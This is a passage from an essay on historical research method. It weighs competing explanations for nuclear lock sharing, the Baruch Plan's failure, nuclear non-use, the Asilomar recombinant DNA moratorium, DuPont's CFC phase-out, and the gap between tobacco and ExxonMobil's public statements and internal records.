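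Hecker's account also gives Ding some support. American laboratories had worked since 1984 with the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, on measuring and tracking nuclear materials. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting such materials. Cooperation with the institute resumed after the Cox report, while the Chinese weapons scientists mostly did not take part. The help therefore went to the institution with which the Americans had the oldest ties. But safeguards for civilian materials are also much less secret than warhead locks, so a cost-benefit account predicts the same pattern.

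The comparison with Russia has a similar problem. Hecker says that the Americans worked with Russian scientists as peers, whereas the Chinese had more to learn. By his figures, China had carried out 45 nuclear tests before the 1996 test ban, the Soviet Union 715 and the United States 1,054. The risk of giving away something new was therefore smaller with Russia. The benefit was also greater, because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left a huge arsenal in a country in turmoil. Russia is the only one of Ding's four cases with both complex technology and extensive cooperation, but it is also the one where the Americans had the strongest reason to help.

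Pakistan fits Ding's argument better. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Bush administration created a secret programme after the attacks of September 2001 to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The administration spent almost $100 million on it over six years but withheld PALs. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to share them, but the State Department and others ruled that this would be illegal, and some officials feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. According to the report, the same fear had kept the Clinton administration from sharing PALs with China. The Bush administration paid for so much other help that it clearly wanted Pakistan's weapons to be safer, so its refusal had something to do with PALs in particular. The legal objection was also stronger than in China's case, because Pakistan is not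 a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

The report should be treated with some caution. Its main sources were unnamed current and former officials, and Columbia Journalism Review (2007) criticised the newspaper for holding the story for three years. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report distorted and exaggerated, and said that Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear. The *Times* also reported a Pakistani suspicion that American-made parts might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. If Pakistan did suspect this, it might have refused the locks had Washington offered them. China had asked for locks, so a recipient's reluctance can't explain the Chinese case.

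This evidence supports a more modest claim than Ding's. Officials thought complex locks were dangerous to share because explaining them could reveal weapon designs, and trusted contacts can reduce that danger. Complexity and cooperation would then both affect the risks that officials weigh, so the two explanations are partly compatible. The weakest part of Ding's claim is the assumption that the government's wish to share was constant. To support it, a researcher would need a dated document in which senior officials approved the transfer of PALs to China or Pakistan, and evidence that the scientists then could not carry it out.

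### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Ding could compare two successes with two failures, but there was only one serious attempt to put atomic energy under international control, and it failed. The American offer changed several times in the eight months before the negotiations began.

- In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, proposed a series of stages. The United Nations would first spread scientific information, then set up inspections, and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses.
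- In December the State Department adopted a version in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes presented it to the Soviet government in Moscow.
- In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.
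- In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American plan. He kept the authority but left mining and refining to private firms, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. According to a history published by OSTI, a US Department of Energy office, Gromyko wanted governments to consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in place. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland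 abstaining.

One explanation of the failure is that Soviet leaders rejected the plan because they thought it would make the American advantage permanent. The plan's text makes this plausible, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until much later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process early on without losing much. If Soviet leaders objected to this order, their own plan should have reversed it, and it did. But this is only a hoop test, since a government with no interest in any agreement could also have made an offer that the other side was certain to refuse.

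Newer Soviet sources help a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a 2020 essay by the historian David Holloway, published with a collection of Soviet documents, finds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully. This weakens the idea that the Soviet position was an oversight or the work of a delegate acting alone. But according to the summary of the collection in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the two men did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. We would expect them to pay close attention whether they were looking for better terms or only trying to avoid blame.

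Some of the new documents couldn't settle the matter whatever they contained. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on 5 December. The telegram is good evidence that the ministry had Baruch's wording before the vote. But according to its heading it arrived unencrypted ("in the clear"), and a diplomat would hardly have put his government's secret motives in it. Papers that Stalin and Molotov exchanged before Gromyko's counterproposal of 19 June would be much more useful, especially if they discussed terms the Soviet Union might have accepted.

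A second explanation is that the Americans were insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. That date is too vague to test the explanation, because officials who gave up before Baruch's speech on 14 June made an offer they didn't mean, while officials who gave up after Gromyko's reply may have been sincere and then disappointed. Some historians think Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest other reasons for his changes: he didn't want to look like a messenger for Acheson and Lilienthal, and he wanted to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word and to keep a role for private firms.

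The argument over the veto is better evidence that both sides were insincere. If a major power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without the Security Council's approval. The veto therefore probably mattered very little. Yet Baruch concentrated on opposing the Soviet demand to keep it, even though the demand for early American disarmament made the Soviet plan unacceptable. His choice seems better suited to winning public support than to reaching an agreement, but he may have honestly overestimated how much the veto mattered.

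The third explanation is secrecy. Bush and his colleague James Conant warned in September 1944 that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before anyone used it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had, so a researcher can only check whether Soviet officials later cited wartime secrecy as a reason for mistrust in their correspondence with one another. Secrecy also caused trouble on the American side when news of a Soviet spy ring broke in early 1946, while Acheson and Lilienthal's committee was at work.

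The last explanation is muddled policymaking. The four versions of the American offer support it, as does Byrnes's change of mind. He had taken a hard line until he found that having the bomb didn't help him in talks with the Soviets. Muddle explains the form of the American offer well, but it doesn't explain the Soviet refusal well unless Soviet leaders would have accepted one of the earlier versions.

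### What an overdetermined outcome can show

An outcome is overdetermined when it had more than one cause and each would have been enough to produce it alone. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the failure of international control was overdetermined, the answer to whether the plan would have succeeded without a particular cause is no, whichever cause is removed. Without American insincerity, the Soviet Union would still have refused. If the Soviet Union had accepted, the Americans might have withdrawn during the early stages, or the Senate might have rejected the treaty.

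The failure alone is weak evidence about its causes, as an invented example shows. Suppose three obstacles to agreement each had a 90 per cent chance of preventing it, independently of the others. The chance of failure would be 99.9 per cent with all three present, 99 per cent with two, and 90 per cent with one. Failure is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with three obstacles as with one. A historian who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability of three obstacles from 50 per cent to about 53.

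The case can't isolate a single cause of the failure, because Soviet rejection, American insincerity and mistrust each predict it with near certainty, and there is no second case in which one was missing and the others were present. More documents about the same failure wouldn't change this, however good they are.

The documents can still show which cause acted first, because a cause that would have been enough may never have had the chance to operate. The Senate, for example, had no chance to reject a treaty because nobody sent it one. The Soviet veto also needs care, because sources disagree about where the vote of December 1946 took place. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center essay places it in the Atomic Energy Commission. The second version fits what followed, since the Security Council asked for another report in March 1947. An abstention in the Commission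 didn't block the plan, so the expectation of a Soviet veto in the Council is what stopped it that winter. A researcher should therefore look for delegates and officials who gave up because they expected a veto.

Smaller decisions within the episode need not be overdetermined. One example is the American move from the March plan to Baruch's version, which was tougher on the Soviet Union. If the growing quarrel with the Soviet Union caused the change, the papers of those who made it should mention events of February and March 1946, such as the spy ring, Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech and the Soviet failure to meet a deadline in Iran. If Baruch's pride or business sympathies caused it, the papers should contain complaints about his role or objections to public ownership of the mines. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee drafted the milder March plan during those same two months, which counts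 somewhat against the quarrel as the sole explanation and in favour of Baruch's personal influence.

### A taboo, a deterrent or a useless weapon

Tannenwald (2009), in *Explaining non-use*, a chapter of *The Nuclear Taboo*, faced a different difficulty because she was explaining something that didn't happen. A negative case has to be one in which the outcome was possible, so *The Nuclear Taboo* examines four occasions on which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only against Japan.

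The most common explanation for non-use is deterrence, meaning that leaders feared nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald calls this explanation wrong or incomplete and argues that a moral prohibition, or taboo, also restrained leaders. She accepts that luck played a part. Other scholars stress that nuclear weapons were often not very useful on the battlefield. *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), a review essay on her book, raises another possibility in its title, that leaders followed a tradition of non-use. Such leaders may worry about their reputation and about setting a precedent without finding nuclear weapons morally unthinkable.

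| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders discuss an enemy's likely nuclear reply | Restraint against an enemy that cannot reply and has no nuclear protector |
| Military utility | Leaders study possible targets, then refuse because few are suitable | Leaders refuse before anyone has studied the targets |
| Taboo | Leaders refuse to consider it, or complain that moral opinion prevents them | Detailed planning in which nobody raises a moral objection |
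| Tradition | Leaders worry about precedent and reputation | Leaders refuse even when they expect no harm to either |

In Korea, deterrence was weak but not absent. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in August 1949, and the United States had far more of them. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the war, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They disliked the restraint, so they had no reason to invent it. Their remark would be very surprising if no such feeling existed, so it is close to a smoking gun for the claim that the two men felt constrained by it.

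However, the remark also shows that they didn't share the moral belief themselves. They were concerned about what other people thought, and a leader who fears criticism is weighing advantages and disadvantages. The evidence from the last months of the war shows that the taboo was a restraint, but not that it was strong enough to prevent a nuclear attack. In May 1953 the council approved plans that included atomic weapons if the war had to be widened, and the July armistice came before anyone had to decide whether to carry them out.

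In Vietnam the explanations are harder to separate. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a 1967 study by four scientists who advised the Pentagon, concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the United States used them, and that the effects would be very damaging if the other side obtained some and used them in response. The first conclusion is about military utility and the second is about deterrence. The study doesn't refute the taboo explanation, because the scientists wrote it on their own initiative and leaders may have ruled out nuclear weapons for other reasons. But anyone who argues that the taboo was decisive in Vietnam has to explain why these practical reasons would not have been enough. If the taboo, military utility and deterrence were each enough to prevent use, then non-use in Vietnam was overdetermined too.

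The Gulf War is the best of the four cases for separating the taboo from deterrence, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally was likely to defend it. Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, writes in his memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), that Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked him about nuclear options against Iraqi troops in the desert. Powell replied that they were not going to let that genie loose. Cheney agreed but asked him to look into it anyway. The resulting study found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

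Powell rejected the idea before he had seen the study, so its findings can't have caused his first reaction, although he may already have doubted that the weapons would be useful. Cheney's request is evidence against a taboo in the strictest sense, since people don't usually ask for a feasibility study of something they consider unthinkable. Powell's phrase about letting the genie loose is ambiguous. He may have been worried about what other countries would do afterwards, which fits a tradition as well as a taboo. As a retired general in 1995, he also had good reason to say that he had dismissed nuclear weapons at once.

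Tannenwald's evidence is strongest against the claim that deterrence explains everything, because it shows that American leaders felt restrained even when retaliation was unlikely. The inference that this restraint was specifically moral is the weakest part of the argument, since leaders who believed in the taboo would often have said similar things to leaders who feared other people's belief in it.

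### What the survey experiments found

If leaders held back partly because they expected public outrage, it matters whether the public would have been outraged. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), reporting on an early version of the first major experiment, explains that a taboo differs from an ordinary preference because people who hold a taboo don't easily change their minds about whether an act is wrong when the costs and benefits change. Researchers can therefore test for a taboo by varying the benefits and seeing whether people's answers change.

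Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and civilian deaths would be the same either way. When both kinds of attack had a 90 per cent chance of success, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half preferred it to the conventional one. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

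A strict taboo held by nearly everyone can't explain such a large change. But when the two attacks were equally effective, most people still preferred the conventional one, so they treated nuclear weapons as different. About half still preferred it when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to destroy a terrorist bomb. Some of them may have been worried about radiation or retaliation, but "weak aversion" describes the average respondent better than it describes this half. The experiment suggests that the public is divided over whether greater effectiveness can justify breaking the rule against using nuclear weapons.

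Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino posed a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States could either continue a ground invasion of Iran that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. A small majority of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the attack even if it killed two million. This is evidence against a nuclear taboo, and it also shows that respondents were willing to set aside the rule against deliberately killing civilians.

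One objection to such surveys is that respondents have nothing at stake. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also criticize the scenarios as fictitious and lacking real political context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using real statements by Donald Trump about nuclear weapons. Unlike the earlier designs, theirs reflects the fact that voters hear about nuclear policy from politicians they already support or oppose. If voters take their views from leaders, public opinion is partly a result of what leaders say and isn't a fully independent restraint on them.

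Another possibility is that leaders worried less about their own voters than about opinion abroad. In NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, American officials expected more people abroad than at home, particularly in western Europe, to doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just. Joshua Schwartz tested part of this idea with surveys in the United States and India. He reports in Lawfare that people supported nuclear attacks by allied or partner countries no less than attacks by their own government. Support for attacks by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 per cent. Schwartz points out that none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. He also did not survey western Europeans or people responding to the politics of 1950. His results therefore weaken the general idea that foreigners would object more, but they do not show that the officials were wrong about opinion in 1950.

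All these surveys are limited as a test of Tannenwald's argument, mainly because she was explaining the decisions of a few leaders between 1945 and 1991. A survey from the 2010s is not evidence of what Eisenhower believed in 1953 or what he thought voters believed. A taboo could have restrained him even if most voters didn't hold it, as long as he thought they did. The surveys do undermine any version of her mechanism that relies on the public's actual beliefs to restrain future leaders. To test the rest, researchers need more private records of cases in which leaders expected a nuclear attack to be useful, did not fear retaliation, and still refused.

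## Testing why scientists and firms restrain themselves

Scientists and firms that limit their own work usually explain why in public, and their explanations tend to flatter them. A biologist who stops an experiment might say she feared an epidemic, and a company that withdraws a chemical might say it followed the science. Both may be telling the truth, but to check this, a researcher needs to know what they did and wrote before they explained themselves publicly.

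### Which parts of the Asilomar story survived

In the familiar story, biologists realised that recombinant DNA could be dangerous, paused their work, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and agreed on rules that kept the public safe. Grace (2015) checked this story in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hoped to learn from it about preparing for risks from AI. She used histories, letters and recorded recollections, and interviewed four people, including the conference organisers Paul Berg and David Baltimore. MIRI notes that nobody separately vetted her conclusions.

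The pause happened much as people remember it. Berg's committee called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments in July 1974, and Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which then paid for most of the research, required the scientists it funded to follow the guidelines issued after Asilomar. Companies also followed the guidelines, although they were not required to.

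The rules cannot be credited with keeping the public safe, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors could have known this in 1975. One of the main safeguards was also weaker than its designers believed. They had disabled a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that it would die outside the laboratory, but the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that it could survive on nutrients from broken wild bacteria. The biologists were not looking far ahead either, since laboratories could already do the experiments that worried them.

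The agreement was less harmonious than the story suggests. The organisers wanted to avoid a vote but held one when participants insisted. They won overwhelmingly, then edited the text again. Stanley Cohen, who voted against the text, later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. He had a reason to play down the majority, but if he was even partly right, the size of the vote is poor evidence of how many people were worried about the hazard.

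### Fear of the hazard and fear of the government

In 1972 Berg's laboratory joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*. The laboratory planned to put the result into living *E. coli* next, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. Grace mentions no official who was threatening to regulate the work at the time, so fear of the hazard explains this decision better than fear of the government does. Berg may also have cared what his colleagues thought of him.

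The next steps fit poorly with a plan to avoid regulation. In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks and, by a smaller majority, to publish their letter in *Science*. If they had mainly wanted to avoid regulation, they could have kept their concerns private. Before Asilomar, the critic Irving Crawford complained that the moratorium letter and the coming meeting were "an open invitation" to bureaucracy. Berg argued decades later that the scientists' openness had won the public's trust. He may have foreseen this in 1974, though it is much easier to see in hindsight.

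There is stronger evidence that scientists feared the government at Asilomar itself. Baltimore warned early on that if they could not agree, others would decide the issue for them. Sydney Brenner, another organiser, repeatedly predicted government interference if they did nothing. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable for any harm they caused. His listeners also learned that the Department of Labor had authority over safety in their laboratories. The conference backed the recommendations the next day.

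The evening session dealt with law and ethics, so it is hard to attribute a change of mind that night to new evidence about the hazard. Berg has called the session the turning point. But in the same interview he said that Brenner's idea of a disabled bacterium had changed many people's minds, and that idea made the hazard itself look manageable. He was speaking more than 35 years later, and even he, the chief organiser, apparently could not say which mattered more. He admitted to Grace that the threat of regulation was part of the motivation, and this is fairly credible because it makes the scientists look less noble.

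So the motives probably changed over time. Fear of the hazard better explains why a few scientists raised the alarm, while fear of lawsuits and outside control helps explain why a large, divided meeting agreed on rules. One of Loke's five factors, a government that looks ready to step in, therefore fits the agreement better than the events that led to the meeting. Later documents may not show what people wanted earlier. Maxine Singer, who had signed the 1973 letter, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". That is good evidence of what she wanted in 1976, but she may not have been thinking about legislation three years earlier.

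Whether self-restraint prevented regulation is a separate question. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, but Berg himself gives much of the credit to the biotechnology company Genentech, whose sale of shares showed politicians that the research was worth money. Local governments did regulate the research, including at Harvard and MIT. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes a hearing that the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held on the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines.

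### DuPont's dated record

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs how the company went from defending CFCs to giving them up.

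| Date | What happened outside DuPont | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, and the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its aerosols | Helped to pay for research, promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, and opposed regulation |
| 1980 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate uses other than aerosols | Helped to set up an industry alliance to resist |
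| Early 1980s | The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of ozone loss to 2–4 per cent | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985 | British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | Kept to its existing position |
| June–September 1986 | Environmental groups and EPA officials called for deep cuts | Studied the effects of rising production, then backed international limits |
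| September 1987 | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in production | Supported the treaty but maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts |
| March 1988 | An international panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | Announced that it would phase out CFCs completely |

Four explanations could account for the change: new science, the prospect of profits from substitutes, expected American regulation, and concern about reputation or liability. The record contains two decisions, one in 1986 and one in 1988, and what explains one may not explain the other.

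DuPont said it followed the science. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's account of the company, quotes its promise to do so from a newspaper advertisement of 30 June 1975. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". The promise is still useful to a researcher because it committed DuPont in advance to a standard of evidence. If science alone drove its decisions, DuPont should have changed its position when the evidence met that standard. But when it changed its position in September 1986, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or a natural process had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The measurements that settled the argument came a year later, just after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

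The company did have some new science of its own, however. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models with up-to-date production figures. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and in almost every scenario continued growth led to significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed. This is what we would expect if the scientists changed the managers' minds. But limiting production could also raise the price of a chemical that had earned poor profits since the late 1970s, so the managers had a commercial reason to find the advice convincing.

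### Profits and expected regulation

The substitutes gave DuPont another commercial reason to give up CFCs. The company expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with few competitors able to make them. Some observers suspected that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith (1998) rules this out in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, since the patents had expired in the 1940s.

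Profit from substitutes cannot explain the timing by itself. DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the work because customers would not buy an expensive chemical while a cheap one was available. Customers were still unwilling in 1986. Only a law restricting CFCs could create a market for the substitutes, so they became attractive when such a law began to look likely.

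Expected regulation fits the dates better. In 1986, Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The EPA was also under legal pressure. According to *Clean Air Warrior*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group had sued the agency and won a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production by 1986. NRDC has an obvious interest in presenting its own lawsuit as important. It also reports that American producers, including DuPont, had already lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market when the United States restricted aerosols and European governments did not. A company that expected more American rules therefore had good reason to want a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors.

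European producers could read the same published science as DuPont, and Maxwell and Briscoe think they had the same long-term interest in substitutes. But their governments had rejected the American approach to aerosols, and the producers didn't follow DuPont's lead in 1986. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and in 1987 they reluctantly accepted limits that still allowed production to grow. This supports the view that DuPont acted differently because of the threat of American regulation, although it may also have been more confident than its rivals of winning the new market.

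The threat of regulation was not enough on its own, since DuPont fought the EPA's proposal in 1980. By 1986 the Antarctic ozone hole had made strict rules much more likely, and international negotiations offered a way to impose them on everyone. It therefore seems best to treat regulation and substitutes as parts of one explanation. Expected regulation determined when DuPont acted, and substitutes gave it a reason to support a treaty. The ozone hole contributed mainly by frightening the public and officials before anyone had established its cause.

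A document from the summer of 1986 showing what information managers had when they approved the production limit could test this further. Evidence that they had sales forecasts for the substitutes would make the commercial explanation much stronger, while evidence that they saw only the ozone models would strengthen the scientific one. Maxwell and Briscoe quote no such document. They relied on press reports, company statements and help from DuPont officials, who had a reputation to protect. Their inference about profit is plausible partly because it is less flattering to DuPont than the company's own account.

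### The 1988 decision

The panel's report appeared on 15 March 1988, and DuPont's policy statement is dated 24 March. The nine-day gap makes it very likely that the report triggered the announcement. It doesn't establish DuPont's motive, because the report showed managers both that ozone loss was worse than the models had predicted and that governments would soon tighten the rules. DuPont's McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel, so the company was well placed to see both.

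Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects "one time that week". Even if he was right, this is weak evidence that money didn't matter, because managers who had concluded in 1986 that their future lay in substitutes had little need to go over the finances again. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1988 decision only accelerated a process already under way, and a competitor at the British company ICI said much the same at the time.

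Concern about reputation explains how DuPont made its 1988 announcement better than it explains why the company changed its policy. Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, argued that other producers would withdraw publicly if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. In 1986, however, the company had waited for the industry alliance to announce its new position first, which a firm that mainly wanted public admiration would be unlikely to do. Maxwell and Briscoe report nothing about fear of lawsuits, so liability remains untested as an explanation.

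Smith finds that DuPont's management was stable across the change of strategy, so new leadership probably doesn't explain it. Maxwell and Briscoe stress that Irving Shapiro, who became chairman in 1974, taught the company to work with regulators. That approach may explain how skilfully DuPont handled the negotiations, but it can't explain why the company changed its position in 1986, because it had already been in place for a decade.

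DuPont's later behaviour provides another test, because some of its substitutes for CFCs, the HCFCs, also damage ozone, though much less. In 1990 a company spokesman urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to phase out CFCs faster. This fits the commercial explanation well, because the company was leaving the CFC market and entering the HCFC market. But DuPont could also have been sincere, since some HCFCs had less than 2 per cent of CFCs' effect on ozone, and banning them early might have kept customers on CFCs for longer.

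### What tobacco and oil companies knew

DuPont's public and private positions had moved in the same direction by the end of 1986, but the tobacco industry's stayed far apart for decades. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told a congressional committee under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Outsiders could compare the two statements only after a law firm employee leaked thousands of pages and lawsuits forced the industry to release millions more.

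The memo shows that a senior officer acknowledged the danger 31 years before the company denied it to Congress. It does not show what Sandefur believed, since he may never have read it. A 1969 memo in which a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product" is better evidence of purpose, because someone who sincerely thought the science was uncertain would probably not have described doubt as something the company made.

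In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News published many of Exxon's internal papers on climate change. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of deliberately cherry-picking statements. The company put some of the papers on its website, listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and invited the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 documents, including those on the company's own list and 36 advertorials from the *New York Times*, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused, that it is serious, and that it can be solved. The table gives their results for the claim that it is real and human-caused.

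| Type of document | Dates | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those that acknowledged the claim without unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one per cent of the advertorials that took a position expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. They agreed with the company that it had not suppressed its research, but pointed out that this did not answer the charge, because few people outside universities read the scientific papers, while the advertorials reached millions.

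One author coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random 36, agreeing on the overall position 89 per cent of the time. This shows that they applied their rules consistently, but not that the rules were right. Under one rule that greatly affects the results, they excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans caused it up to 1995, because scientists had not yet reached a consensus. Without that rule, only 17 per cent of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged the claim, 61 per cent combined acknowledgement with doubt, and 22 per cent expressed only doubt. The internal documents still differ from the advertorials, but the contrast is then between mixed discussion inside the company and one-sided discussion in public.

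The documents' dates and the companies behind them cause more difficulty. All but two of the internal documents predate the 1990 consensus, while most of the advertorials came later, though Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they compared only overlapping years. They treated Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil as one company, although the two merged only in 1999. By 1988–89 Exxon had a communications plan that aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and the first advertorial on the subject appeared in 1989. But the early advertorials were Mobil's, so Exxon's plan cannot explain them without evidence that the two companies coordinated.

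Pairs of documents from the same company avoid this problem. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. The primer rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. In 1997 a Mobil advertorial claimed that nobody yet knew what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet. After Mobil merged with Exxon, an ExxonMobil advertorial in 2000 used ocean temperature data in a way that the scientist who produced them called "very misleading". The following year the company's main climate scientist co-authored an international report that attributed most of the recent warming to human activities. These pairs are stronger evidence than the percentages because they don't depend on how anyone coded the other documents.

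The argument continued in the journal, which published a comment by V. Swarup and a response, *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020). The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the original study, which is a reason to check the coding. Readers can check it because Supran and Oreskes published supporting quotations for every document.

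### Comparing public statements with private records

A public statement is weak evidence of motive until someone can compare it with private records. A reader of Mobil's advertorial in 1997 could not tell whether the company was honestly sceptical or knew better, because it would have published much the same text in either case. With the 1995 primer, a researcher can tell which was true. Private records can also support a public statement. Steed and McFarland's 1986 models make DuPont's claim to have followed the science more believable than its advertisements could.

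But researchers cannot choose which private records they see. Lawyers and journalists look for files where they already suspect wrongdoing. Suppose that 100 firms learn that a product is dangerous and 20 of them mislead the public. If lawsuits open the files of 15 of those 20 but only five of the other 80, three-quarters of the open archives will come from firms that misled the public, although only a fifth of the firms did so. Someone who read every available page could still wrongly conclude that firms usually mislead the public about hazards.

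This bias also affects comparisons between the cases. The evidence on tobacco comes largely from papers that the companies tried to keep secret, while the evidence on DuPont comes largely from public statements and officials who agreed to help. Some of the apparent difference in the companies' conduct may therefore come from the difference in sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses examples from consumer products and energy to argue for independent checks on companies' safety claims. Such examples can show that deception is possible, but not how common it is.

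To estimate how common restraint is, a researcher could start with the CFC producers, since they all learned of the ozone hypothesis at about the same time. The most useful records would be the minutes of the meetings at which managers first discussed the hypothesis. A firm that refused to release its minutes should stay in the sample as an unknown.

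## Testing explanations of safety failures inside organisations

To explain an accident, a researcher usually has to trace a long series of small choices that seemed unimportant to the people who made them. The political scientist Scott Sagan did this for American nuclear weapons, to find out which of two theories about dangerous organisations was closer to the truth. The sociologist Diane Vaughan did it for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but had to give up that explanation.

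### Two theories of dangerous organisations

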